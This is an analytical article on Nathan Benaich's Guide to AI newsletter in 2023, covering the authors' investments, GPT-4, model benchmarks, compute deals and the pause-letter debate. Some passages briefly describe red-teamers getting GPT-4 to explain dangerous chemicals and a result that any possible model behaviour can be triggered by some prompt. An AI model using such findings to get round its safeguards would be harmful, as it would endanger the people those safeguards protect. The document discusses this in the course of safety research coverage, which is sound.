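# Nathan Benaich's Guide to AI newsletter in 2023: the generative AI boom and the politics of extinction risk

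## The newsletter, its authors and their interests

Guide to AI was a free monthly newsletter about artificial intelligence. Its authors in 2023 were the investor Nathan Benaich and several colleagues at Air Street Capital, a London venture capital firm. Air Street buys shares in young companies that build their products around AI, and makes its money if those companies are later bought or listed on a stock exchange, so the authors had a financial stake in the industry they covered. In 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, investors rushed into the field and politicians began to argue about whether the technology could threaten human survival.

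### Format, calendar and readership

The issue of 8 January is typical. Air Street Capital called it "editorialized", which is accurate because most items summarise a piece of news and then judge it. Some announcements from the firm (events, op-eds, podcast appearances) were followed by sections on life science, geopolitics, hardware and large technology companies. Then came many research papers, each with a technical summary, and finally a list of funding rounds and "exits" (sales of companies). The headings changed from month to month, and life science was often left out.

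The newsletter was a fast digest, and its authors were open about this. In the April issue, Air Street Capital (2023) recommended a 155-page Microsoft paper on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, while admitting that nobody on the newsletter had read it in detail yet.

Issues normally covered the month before the one in which they appeared. The sign-offs give the dates and the names.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Signed by |
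|---|---|---|
| 8 January | December 2022 | Benaich, Othmane Sebbouh |
| 5 February | January | Benaich, Sebbouh |
| 5 March | February | Benaich, Sebbouh |
| 2 April | March | Benaich, Sebbouh |
| 21 May | April | Benaich, Sebbouh |
| 4 June | May | Benaich, Sebbouh |
| 2 July | June | Benaich, Sebbouh, Alex Chalmers |
| 6 August | Special issue on the firm's conference | Benaich, Corina Gurau |
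| 12 October | Letter launching the annual report | Benaich |
| 5 November | October and the first days of November | Benaich, Chalmers, Gurau |
| 10 December | November and the first days of December | Benaich, Chalmers |

The regular digest seems to have paused in September and October, when the team was finishing its annual report. Air Street's archived copies of several 2023 issues now open with the name State of AI, though *Your guide to AI* (Benaich, 2024) still used the old name in September 2024.

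The newsletter had 21,000 subscribers at the start of April. Air Street Capital's *State of AI newsletter May 2023* (2023) reported 22,000 seven weeks later. In a review of the year dated 7 January 2024, Benaich put the figure at nearly 25,000, up from 18,000 a year before. These are the firm's own counts of sign-ups, not readers.

### The authors

Benaich trained in biology before he became an investor. His biography in *State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, 2023) lists a degree from Williams College in the United States and a Cambridge doctorate in cancer research. Fortune (2020) reports that he used machine learning in his doctoral work. He has invested in technology companies since 2013 and, according to Tech.eu's *Nathan Benaich's Air Street raises $232M Fund III* (2026), founded Air Street in 2019. He is the firm's only general partner, the person who decides what a fund buys.

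Benaich also runs London.AI, a series of meet-ups for researchers and company founders, and the Research and Applied AI Summit (RAAIS). The summit is a one-day conference that drew about 200 people in June 2023 and supports a foundation for open-source AI. The August issue (Air Street Capital, 2023) consists entirely of notes on the summit's talks.

Sebbouh, who signed every issue from January to July, was a doctoral student in machine learning in Paris and a venture fellow at Air Street, under a scheme that brings researchers and engineers into the firm full- or part-time. Gurau, also a venture fellow, had spent four and a half years at Wayve, a London self-driving software company. That background probably helps to explain why the November issue follows robotics research so closely. It also means that a former Wayve employee co-signed the August and November issues, which described the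 company's video model GAIA-1.

Benaich hired Chalmers from the communications consultancy Milltown Partners to lead policy work and strategic communications for Air Street and the companies it owned shares in. The year review dates the hiring to August, but the 2 July issue already carries Chalmers's name. Benaich listed "several Guide to AI newsletters" alongside policy essays among the things the firm had produced since Chalmers arrived. By the autumn, then, one of the newsletter's authors was employed to advance the firm's policy positions, which is relevant to the November and December issues whether or not their arguments are sound.

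The text switches between "I", "we" and "Nathan". The May issue mostly uses "I" and clearly gives Benaich's opinions, but elsewhere an opinion could belong to any of the people who signed.

### The State of AI Report and its vocabulary

Air Street's better-known publication is the State of AI Report, a free annual slide deck that reviews the year in AI and makes predictions for the next. The sixth edition, published on 12 October 2023, was 163 pages long. In the covering letter, Air Street Capital's *Welcome to the State of AI Report* (2023), Benaich claimed that five of the previous year's nine predictions had been correct.

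*State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) was the first edition with a section on safety, and the newsletter's April issue mentioned it six months before the 2023 edition came out. In that issue, Benaich and Sebbouh recalled that the section was added because in 2021 they had counted fewer than 100 researchers working on alignment at the major AI laboratories, and that they were criticized for publishing the number. CryptoGlobe's *Highlights from the 2023 State of AI Report* (2023) misdated the section's debut to 2023, probably because Air Street's launch text, reproduced in Climateer Invest's *State of AI Report 2023* (2023), advertised "a new Safety section".

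Ian Hogarth, another investor, co-wrote the 2022 edition. Benaich still called Hogarth "my State of AI Report co-author" in May 2023, when the newsletter discussed Hogarth's *Financial Times* essay on slowing down AI. By October Hogarth had stepped back from the report to run a British government taskforce, and *State of AI Report 2023* credited only Benaich and Air Street Capital (Benaich, 2023). The 2022 edition was quite direct about danger. One of its forecasts, that investors would put more than $100 million into alignment organisations within a year, referred to "the risk we are facing by letting AI capabilities run ahead of safety".

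Three terms from these publications recur throughout the debates of 2023.

A *foundation model* is a large model trained on a broad range of data. Its developer or others then adapt it to many uses. The most familiar kind are the language models behind chatbots, which learn to predict text and then receive further training to answer questions. This second step can be very cheap. The April issue describes how Stanford researchers further trained LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on 52,000 instructions with answers and got a working assistant for less than $600. Lawmakers therefore had to decide whether to regulate the few companies that train the base models or the many that build on them.

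*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is difficult because training rewards something measurable that only stands in for the real goal. Air Street Capital's *The State of AI 2023 July* (2023) gave the example of a competition, with a prize pool of $250,000, to find tasks on which language models got worse as they got bigger. On such tasks, the models got better at predicting text but worse at the task itself. The standard remedy in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, typically tens of thousands of times, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the first model to score well with the second. Alignment was commercially valuable as well as a precaution. Benaich and Sebbouh pointed out in Air Street Capital's *State of AI newsletter February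 2023* (2023) that this technique came out of safety research and was also widely thought to be the main reason ChatGPT worked so well.

*Extinction risk* is the possibility that advanced AI could end humanity, for instance if people lose control of a system whose aims conflict with theirs, or if someone uses AI to build a weapon. *Existential risk*, often shortened to x-risk, also includes permanent catastrophes that leave survivors. Neither term covers the harms that regulators were already dealing with in 2023, such as breaches of privacy.

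### Air Street's money

Air Street's first fund was small. Benaich told Fortune (2020) that it would make 20 to 25 investments averaging about $700,000, mostly in companies just getting started. It ended up making 19. The second fund, of $121,212,121, closed in September 2023, during the AI boom, and a third fund, of $232 million, followed in 2026.

Some of the people whose money Benaich manages work at companies the newsletter covered every month. Twitter and Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior researchers, invested in Air Street Capital's first fund. In *Entering our second epoch*, the firm's announcement of its second fund, Benaich thanked individual investors from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. The May issue welcomed Google's merger of its two AI laboratories and named Dean as the new chief scientist without mentioning his investment in Air Street. There is little sign, however, that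 investing secured favorable coverage. When Twitter published its recommendation algorithm, the April issue said that Twitter had no reputation for innovation in the field and noted, with an exclamation mark, that one component had not been retrained for years.

The newsletter often mentions companies in which the firm or Benaich personally has a holding. The year review names many of these companies and the issues name others, so readers can check how consistently the newsletter identified them as holdings at the time.

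| Company | Business | Treatment in the 2023 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Adept | AI agents that operate software | April: identified as a holding. November: not identified |
| ClipDrop | Image editing | April: identified |
| Valence Discovery | Drug design | June: identified |
| Profluent | Protein design | February: identified |
| Exscientia | Drug design | February: identified. April and June: not identified |
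| Poolside | AI for writing code | June: identified |
| Lambda Automata | Defence technology | November: identified |
| Enveda | Medicines from plants | January: identified. May: not identified |
| Synthesia | Video avatars | July: not identified |
| Contextual AI | Language models for businesses | July: not identified |
| Crusoe Energy | Data centres | November: not identified |

The newsletter told readers when an Air Street fund had just invested in a company or sold one. Air Street Capital's *The State of AI 2023 June* (2023), for example, disclosed that the firm had co-led Valence's first funding round. When a holding came up again later, the newsletter usually did not repeat the disclosure. It never disclosed an interest in Synthesia, Contextual AI or Crusoe, which Benaich's year review lists among investments made personally or before Air Street existed. The August issue also mentions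 a conference panel with speakers from Enveda and Tractable, without disclosing that Tractable is on the same list.

The newsletter seems to have left some of Benaich's investments unlabelled because it was informal and had no disclosure policy, not because he was hiding them. He publicly named Synthesia, Contextual AI and Crusoe as investments a few weeks after the last issue, and most of the unlabelled items are a line or two about a funding round. The omissions matter more for tone than for facts. A reader in July who learned that Synthesia "seems to be relentlessly growing" had no way of knowing that the author would profit from that growth.

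Investing also gave the authors knowledge that most commentators lacked. Air Street looked closely at 444 possible investments in 2023, and anyone who does that learns what start-ups charge, what they pay for computing power and which research groups are about to become companies. The newsletter is therefore a well-informed source on prices, products and technical claims. Its views on regulation are harder to assess. Adept and Poolside were building their own models, and strict rules on foundation models could have raised their costs directly. An investor in such companies might oppose those rules because they are bad or because they are expensive, and may not be able to tell the two motives apart.

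### Campaigns and contacts

Air Street also lobbied openly. Its longest campaign concerned university spinouts, companies that academics form around their research. British universities often took a large share of a spinout's equity at the start, and from 2021 Benaich's site Spinout.fyi collected data on these deals to press for better terms. The newsletter promoted the campaign in February and March, and in June urged readers to answer a government survey about spinouts. In December Air Street Capital (2023) reported that an independent review for the government had adopted many of its proposals. Benaich claims that the campaign prompted the review, but this is his own account as a campaigner. The reforms included smaller university stakes and faster deals. They help investors as well as founders, because the equity that universities give up is available to others.

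The March issue shows a similar overlap. In it, Air Street Capital (2023) called for a national computing facility that start-ups could use very cheaply, so that they would no longer have to sell shares to pay for cloud computing. This may well be sound policy, but it would also protect existing shareholders, including venture funds, from dilution. In the spring, Benaich argued in the *Financial Times* that European governments should take military innovation seriously. Air Street announced its investment in Lambda Automata in the autumn and published a report criticising European defence procurement in December.

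These campaigns gave the firm ties to British policymakers. Air Street contributed to a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, an influential think tank, and Benaich spoke on its panel with a Labour MP who chaired a parliamentary committee. The firm's writing on AI policy led to an appearance before a House of Lords committee. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a former Air Street venture fellow, became the first frontier AI researcher at the government's technology department and advised on safety before Hogarth's taskforce existed.

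The firm's commitments were not entirely consistent. In the September fund announcement, Benaich promised investors more "pushing back against doomerism and regulatory capture", meaning predictions of AI catastrophe and attempts by established companies to shape regulation to suit themselves. Meanwhile Hogarth, a former co-author, and Rajkumar, a former fellow, had gone to work on the British government's response to those predictions. The newsletter mentioned its connection to Hogarth in May and July. Air Street Capital's *State of AI November 2023* (2023) praised the government's summit on AI safety and reported its plans for a safety institute, but named neither Hogarth nor Rajkumar.

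## How the newsletter covered the generative AI boom

### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

Generative AI refers to models that produce text, images, video, code or molecular designs. By January 2023, many venture investors were relabelling their existing holdings as generative AI. In Air Street Capital's January issue, Benaich and Sebbouh joked about the number of firms presenting "our (retrofitted) generative AI portfolio". They were willing to tolerate the trend if it drew attention to protein design, a field Air Street had invested in. In the June issue from Air Street Press (2023), the website that hosts the newsletter, the authors were amused that the drug design company Exscientia, one of Air Street's own holdings, now marketed its software as a "generative AI platform".

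Benaich and Sebbouh were cautious about ChatGPT as a business. Reuters had reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $200 million in 2023, while a proposed share sale valued the company at $29 billion, or 145 times that revenue. Google's executives had declared a "code red" over the threat to their search engine. The two doubted that ChatGPT could displace Google Search, mainly because nobody outside OpenAI, and perhaps nobody inside it, knew how much it would cost to run the chatbot for as many people as use Google.

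Air Street Capital's March issue summarised an estimate by SemiAnalysis that a ChatGPT answer cost 0.36 cents, while Google made a profit of about 0.55 cents on a search. Adding a chatbot answer to every search would therefore use up about two thirds of that profit. SemiAnalysis put the total cost at up to $36 billion a year, which implies ten trillion searches. The newsletter treated this as an upper bound, which was sensible because no search engine would need to run the full model on every query. The same issue reported that OpenAI had just cut its price for developers tenfold, to $0.002 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If prices could fall that far in one step, the cost of chatbot answers would not protect Google for long.

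Google's first response to ChatGPT, a chatbot called Bard, made a factual mistake in its launch demonstration, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value that day. Benaich and Sebbouh thought investors should have worried about Google's panic instead of the mistake, since ChatGPT constantly made factual mistakes too. They were more impressed by Meta's LLaMA. The version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most benchmarks. Someone leaked the model before the issue went out, so anyone could build on it.

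OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, shortly before the pause letter. Air Street Capital's April issue gave it more space than any other product of the year. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 accepted images as well as text, that it was trained on public and licensed data and then with human feedback, and that it could take in 8,192 tokens at a time, or 32,768 in a larger version. It withheld the model's size and design, its hardware and computing power, and how the training data was assembled. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons, so readers could not tell how much each one mattered.

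The newsletter reported that GPT-4 "scores 90%" on the Uniform Bar Exam for American lawyers, against 10% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. These numbers are percentiles. OpenAI's technical report gives GPT-4 298 points out of 400, about 75%, and estimates that this would beat roughly nine in ten human candidates. GPT-3.5 got 213 points, or 53%. The improvement is large, but it is 21 percentage points rather than 80. Human scores cluster in the middle, so a moderate gain in points was enough to pass most candidates. The newsletter did warn that because the training data was secret, everyone had to trust OpenAI that it didn't include the exam questions.

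The newsletter also described OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4 in some detail. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to attack the model, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk. When experts got it to explain how to make dangerous chemicals, OpenAI collected extra training data to teach it to refuse. OpenAI also used GPT-4 as a judge during training, to reward the model for refusing unsafe requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but the newsletter did not report how often GPT-4 still did so. The newsletter expressed more concern about plugins, which let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and order groceries, and called them probably "the most safety-critical step yet".

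The verdict that GPT-4 was the best model available stayed true for about a year, according to a capabilities index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

### Moats, open models and benchmark marketing

In the spring someone leaked a Google document arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy, and that open-source developers would overtake both. Benaich declined to pick a winner in the May issue from Air Street Press (2023), arguing that the field was moving too fast for confident forecasts and that technical secrets would not stay secret. He expected specialised models to handle the most valuable tasks and large general models the rest. In the long run, he thought, one of the best moats was to be a supplier that managers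 could choose without risking their jobs.

The leaked document has so far proved a poor business forecast. The programmer Simon Willison, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion and Anthropic's reached $65 billion. Both companies sell access to models whose inner workings they keep secret. But Anthropic overtook OpenAI even though OpenAI had the most famous product and a long head start. Benaich's caution looks better than either extreme, and his remark about trusted suppliers fits Anthropic, which told its investors that it had 6,000 customers each spending over $100,000 a year.

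By the autumn the mood was less certain. In his October letter (Air Street Press, 2023), Benaich cited data from the venture firm Sequoia showing that users often abandoned generative AI products. He also calculated that investment in AI would have fallen 40% in a year without the generative AI boom.

Air Street Capital's December issue covered a rush of new models, led by Google's Gemini. Gemini's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, were disputed. When each model saw five example questions first, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Gemini Ultra, the largest version, scored 83.7%. Google's launch material instead highlighted Gemini Ultra's score of 90.0% under a procedure labelled CoT@32, and compared it with GPT-4's 86.4%. The newsletter reported the like-for-like comparison but mistook CoT@32 for reading comprehension with a 32,000-token input. CoT stands for "chain of thought",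 and 32 is the number of attempts. The model reasons through each question 32 times and gives the most common answer if enough attempts agree. GPT-4 also improved under this procedure, to 87.3%, so Gemini's lead was smaller than Google's advertising suggested.

Days later the French company Mistral released a model by posting a download link with no commentary. The model contained eight "expert" networks, only two of which processed each token, which kept running costs down. The issue also reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded that year, had released a 67-billion-parameter model that beat the comparable version of Meta's Llama 2 at reasoning, coding and Chinese. DeepSeek and Elon Musk's company xAI both tested their models on a Hungarian school mathematics exam published after xAI had collected its training data, which partly addressed the concern about leaked questions that the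 April issue had raised.

DeepSeek stayed close behind the leaders. Its V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored about 150 on Epoch AI's index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the day before V4 Pro, scored 161.

### The Inflection "round trip"

The July issue has the clearest example of how money moved in the boom. Inflection AI, a 35-person start-up led by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. Microsoft and the chip designer NVIDIA led the round, and Bill Gates, Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt joined it. Inflection planned to spend the money on a cluster of 22,000 H100s, NVIDIA's best AI chip, at the cloud company CoreWeave. Air Street Press estimated the cost at close to $1 billion, assuming a three-year lease.

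| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the money raised | $1.0 billion ÷ $1.3 billion | about 77% |
| Cost per chip | $1.0 billion ÷ 22,000 | about $45,000 |
| Hours in three years | 3 × 365 × 24 | 26,280 |
| Cost per chip-hour | $45,455 ÷ 26,280 | about $1.70 |

The hourly figure assumes that Inflection kept every chip busy day and night. On that assumption, Inflection was paying roughly a quarter of what a small customer would pay by the month. In March NVIDIA had advertised a rented system of eight chips from $37,000 a month, or about $6.30 per chip-hour.

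The newsletter called this a "round trip" because suppliers of computing were giving a start-up money that it would spend on computing. For example, if NVIDIA invested $200 million in Inflection and CoreWeave then bought $600 million of chips to serve the lease, NVIDIA would report $600 million of sales, a third of them funded by its own cash, and would also own shares in Inflection. (These amounts are invented because the issue did not break down the round by investor.) Such sales are real, since someone uses the chips, but they are weaker evidence of demand than sales to a customer who pays out of its own revenue. If investors lose interest in start-ups, the supplier loses customers just as its shares in them lose value.

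The newsletter said the deal "undoubtedly" implied a round trip. That was too strong for Microsoft, which has its own cloud business, because the cluster was going to CoreWeave. The claim is much stronger for NVIDIA, which profits whichever cloud company buys its chips. The same issue repeated a joke that funding for model builders was really "going to NVIDIA's pockets", and on these figures about three quarters of Inflection's money was going to computing.

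### Had scaling reached a plateau?

The July issue also cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company was not yet training GPT-5 and needed new techniques first. The newsletter took this as another sign that adding data, parameters and computing power was approaching a plateau, though at a high level of performance. It concluded that further progress would need technical innovation, and that companies could now concentrate on building businesses because they had a better idea of what language models would be able to do.

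Researchers measure pretraining, the text-prediction stage of training, by "loss", or how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that pretraining had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On this measure, the newsletter was roughly right about OpenAI for more than two years.

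Capabilities kept improving anyway. Air Street's own State of AI Report (2024) described leading models as increasingly alike until OpenAI released o1, which used more computation on each problem. OpenAI trained such "reasoning models" by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may be smaller elsewhere.

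The flat stretch may also not have reflected a limit of the method. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Some evidence from outside OpenAI supports this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and data. They found that better data between 2019 and 2025 was worth a twelvefold increase in computing power, and better model designs were worth a further 3.7-fold increase. Their models used millions of times less computation than a frontier system, so the result may not carry over to frontier systems.

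In July 2023 there were decent reasons to expect trouble. The June issue had covered research showing that repeating the same training text more than about four times brought little benefit, and in October Benaich cited a forecast that high-quality text could run out within two years. Altman's remark was much weaker evidence, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 less than four months earlier, and nearly three years had separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. The first conclusion, that innovation would have to drive progress, turned out to describe reasoning models well. The second was wrong, because businesses that planned around the language models of 2023 were relying on systems that would soon be obsolete.

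### Agents that could not be trusted

AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source programs, were widely discussed on social media in the spring of 2023. Each gave a goal to a language model, which broke it into steps and carried them out with other software. Benaich thought such systems were "not there yet". In the May issue he wrote that if one failed him within one or two tries, he lost trust and went back to his old way of working.

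The arithmetic supported his view. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will finish a 20-step task only 36% of the time. To reach 90%, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. The models of 2023 fell far short of that, and they were bad at detecting their own errors.

Benaich was less careful in October, when the State of AI Report wrongly predicted that self-improving agents would beat the best existing results in a complex environment within a year.

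Agents have improved a lot since then. METR measures the length of tasks, by how long they take a human, that a model can complete half the time. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* gives 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and two hours or more for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a gain of at least 200-fold. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to Benaich's test. It measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

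An agent that fails more than half of its freelance jobs still needs supervision. Coding agents have a milder version of the same problem. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, about half of the code changes that passed automated tests were not good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept. That study predates the strongest current models. Benaich's scepticism about agents was right for 2023 and for some time afterwards, but it would now be badly out of date as a general dismissal of them.

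### NVIDIA's lead

In June Benaich repeated what he had told the *Financial Times*, that NVIDIA's lead was "likely worth a couple of years" because of its dominance in the software that AI developers use. The newsletter had good evidence for the lead itself. Air Street counted the chips named in open-source AI papers from 2022 and found 21,452 mentions of NVIDIA and 257 of Google's TPUs. The programmer George Hotz had founded a company to fix the software for AMD's rival chips and given up within two weeks, though the company later resumed the work.

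In June 2023, Benaich estimated that NVIDIA's lead would last a couple of years, which proved too short. In July 2025, NVIDIA became the first company worth $4 trillion, four times its value when he was writing. Google's TPUs had become a serious alternative by then, but mostly for a few very large customers. Two years was still a defensible guess in 2023, because chip designs take years to reach the market and NVIDIA's biggest customers had strong reasons to develop their own. But Benaich underestimated how much demand would grow, which allowed NVIDIA's rivals to expand without displacing it.

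### What became of the companies and the forecasts

Inflection stopped competing with OpenAI in March 2024, nine months after the funding round, when Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff and paid to license the company's models. Amazon made a similar deal in June 2024 with Adept, the Air Street holding that had raised $350 million to build office agents, hiring its founders and licensing its technology. Air Street's State of AI Report (2024) called such deals "pseudo-acquisitions" and attributed them to the cost of staying at the frontier and the lack of a workable business model. Stability AI, which had bought Air Street's holding ClipDrop in March 2023, sold it to the marketing software company Jasper less than a year later.

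Mistral was four weeks old when it raised its first €105 million. In July, Guide to AI wrote that the round made the $270 million raised by Cohere, a four-year-old Canadian rival, look almost like "a reality check". In September 2025, the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML led an investment that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion.

The October 2023 report made ten predictions for the following year. The State of AI Report (2026), in a public audit of its own record, counts five as correct, two as partly right and three as wrong. Learn Prompting's *Key Takeaways from State of AI Report 2024 and 2025 Predictions* lists the individual grades. The three wrong predictions were one about agents, one that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, and one that banks would set up funds to lend start-ups money for chips. The audit adds that later events made its grade for the $1 billion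 prediction out of date. The predicted return of stock market listings for AI companies counted as partly right because the chip company Cerebras had filed for a listing but not yet completed it.

Air Street grades its own predictions, as the audit acknowledges. The audit attributes most of the misses to timing. Although Air Street is a venture capital firm, its predictions about investment in the reports from 2018 to 2024 scored 38%, compared with 75% for its predictions about how companies would behave. These scores give half marks for partial hits, and there were only four investment predictions.

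## The pause letter and the extinction statement, March to June 2023

### The request and its signatories

On 29 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

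Laboratories and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and independent experts would audit compliance. Other AI research could continue. Among other measures, the signatories also wanted governments to create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm and fund safety research.

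Staff at the institute wrote the letter after consulting several experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. It had 27,565 signatories by 5 May, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Most of the prominent signatories were asking others to pause their work. The institute's list of them includes three DeepMind researchers and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

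### Four objections

Benaich and Sebbouh gave the letter one paragraph in Air Street Capital's issue of 2 April and spent most of it on the criticism, relaying four objections. The Future of Life Institute had already replied to several of these on 31 March in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), but Benaich and Sebbouh did not mention the replies.

Some critics thought six months was far too short. The newsletter's example was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Benaich and Sebbouh wrote that his article in *TIME* predicted that AI would by default destroy humanity and "(crazily) invoked bombing GPU clusters if they don't abide". GPU clusters are the banks of chips used to train AI models.

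That is harsh but mostly accurate. Yudkowsky predicted that "everyone will die" if development went ahead, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* also says nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. But Yudkowsky meant the strikes as a way for states to enforce an international ban, and "if they don't abide" makes them sound like a threat to companies that ignored the open letter. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article was also alarmed, and read it as a call for pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers.

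The newsletter also left out that Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called a six-month moratorium "better than no moratorium" and expressed respect for the people who had signed the pause letter, so the article does not argue against the pause. The newsletter used the word "crazily" without explaining his reasoning. If a large training run would probably kill everyone, a nuclear war with survivors is the smaller disaster, and it makes sense to risk one to stop the run. The premise is the weak point, and most of the newsletter's readers would have rejected it, but Benaich and Sebbouh did not discuss it.

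Other critics expected the laboratories to carry on in secret, since so much money was at stake. The institute suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above a set quantity of computation, because most researchers considered this a good proxy for a model's power and very few companies could manage runs of that size. A rule that applies once a chip or a training run exceeds a set number is called a performance threshold. Inspectors could measure compliance with such a rule, but in March 2023 there were no inspectors. The signatories hoped the pause would lead to tracking of computing power, so at first the pause would have had to rely on trust. That would have been difficult even among the signatories. In May Air Street Press reported that X Corp, the company of Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, had bought 10,000 NVIDIA chips for an AI project.

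The institute had better answers on competition. It argued that the laboratories' leaders probably wanted a pause but could not stop alone, and that a joint commitment would relieve the pressure to continue. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which was reasonable at the time, since GPT-4 remained the best model available for about a year.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain laboratory, said there was no realistic way to stop every team from scaling up language models "unless governments step in". The signatories had asked governments to do that if the companies failed to act. Benaich and Sebbouh didn't report this request, so in the newsletter Ng seems to have noticed a point the signatories missed. Ng and the signatories disagreed about whether governments should step in. Ng thought that pausing technologies which officials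 did not understand would be anti-competitive and "awful innovation policy". The institute cited the 1970s, when biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, agreed on rules at the Asilomar conference of 1975 and then resumed. But those biologists were mostly academics who stopped their own experiments and had no investors waiting for a product.

The last complaint was that sensational wording obscured what AI systems could do. The signatories had asked, for instance, whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The institute conceded that it might be wrong about how soon such systems would arrive, but said the consequences would be profound if it was right. It also insisted it cared about present harms such as discrimination, and gave examples of misuse. In one, researchers showed in 2022 that a model for designing medicines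 could design biochemical weapons.

None of this quite answers the complaint about evidence. To support their claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", the signatories cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Microsoft's long study of the same model. Both companies were selling GPT-4. The critics had a point here, although the models have since improved so much that the claim now looks premature rather than wrong.

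### Safety as good engineering

Benaich and Sebbouh argued that safety and alignment work deserved funding "regardless of where you stand" on the larger risks, because it leads to robust software that does not "go haywire". To show how neglected the work had been, they cited their 2021 count of fewer than 100 alignment researchers. They did not say whether they supported the pause.

This argument is a good way to raise money from people who do not believe in extinction risk, and it is supported by the fact that ChatGPT drew on safety research. But it justifies only as much safety work as customers will pay for. A company repairs a fault when the fault costs it more than the repair, and harm to outsiders often costs it nothing. A model that reliably helped a user design a pathogen would be robust software for that user. The argument also leaves out timing, which was the subject of the letter.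 Someone who wants more alignment research still has to decide whether training should wait for it.

### The disagreement with Hogarth

In April Ian Hogarth, still Benaich's co-author, argued in a *Financial Times* essay for slowing the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at almost any intellectual task. He called it "God-like AI". Today in the Markets' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* reprints the essay, which opens at a London dinner in February where AI experts discussed the latest breakthroughs and the billions of dollars being invested in the field. Hogarth warned that such a system might be beyond human control or understanding and, in a passage quoted in Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), that it "could usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race".

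Hogarth argued that companies were competing to build something they did not know how to control, and that none wanted to be the one that slowed down. He urged them to collaborate, spend more on alignment and accept government oversight. According to a column that Today in the Markets also carried, Hogarth wanted legislators to question the laboratories' leaders under oath about safety. He also proposed an international agency to research AGI, modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which would end the commercial race.

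Benaich replied in the May issue from Air Street Press. He wrote that it was "certainly true" that investment in what models can do had vastly outstripped work on understanding and controlling them. But he was "not in the camp" that expected AGI to end human life, and he wanted AI to be reliable, robust and safe like any other powerful technology. He argued that "invoking deities, loss of life and livelihood" was not a productive way to reach a pragmatic outcome.

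Benaich then quoted a theoretical result about language models that fits Hogarth's case well. If a model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour, and longer prompts make it more likely. Training that makes bad behaviour rare therefore does not make a model safe from a determined attacker.

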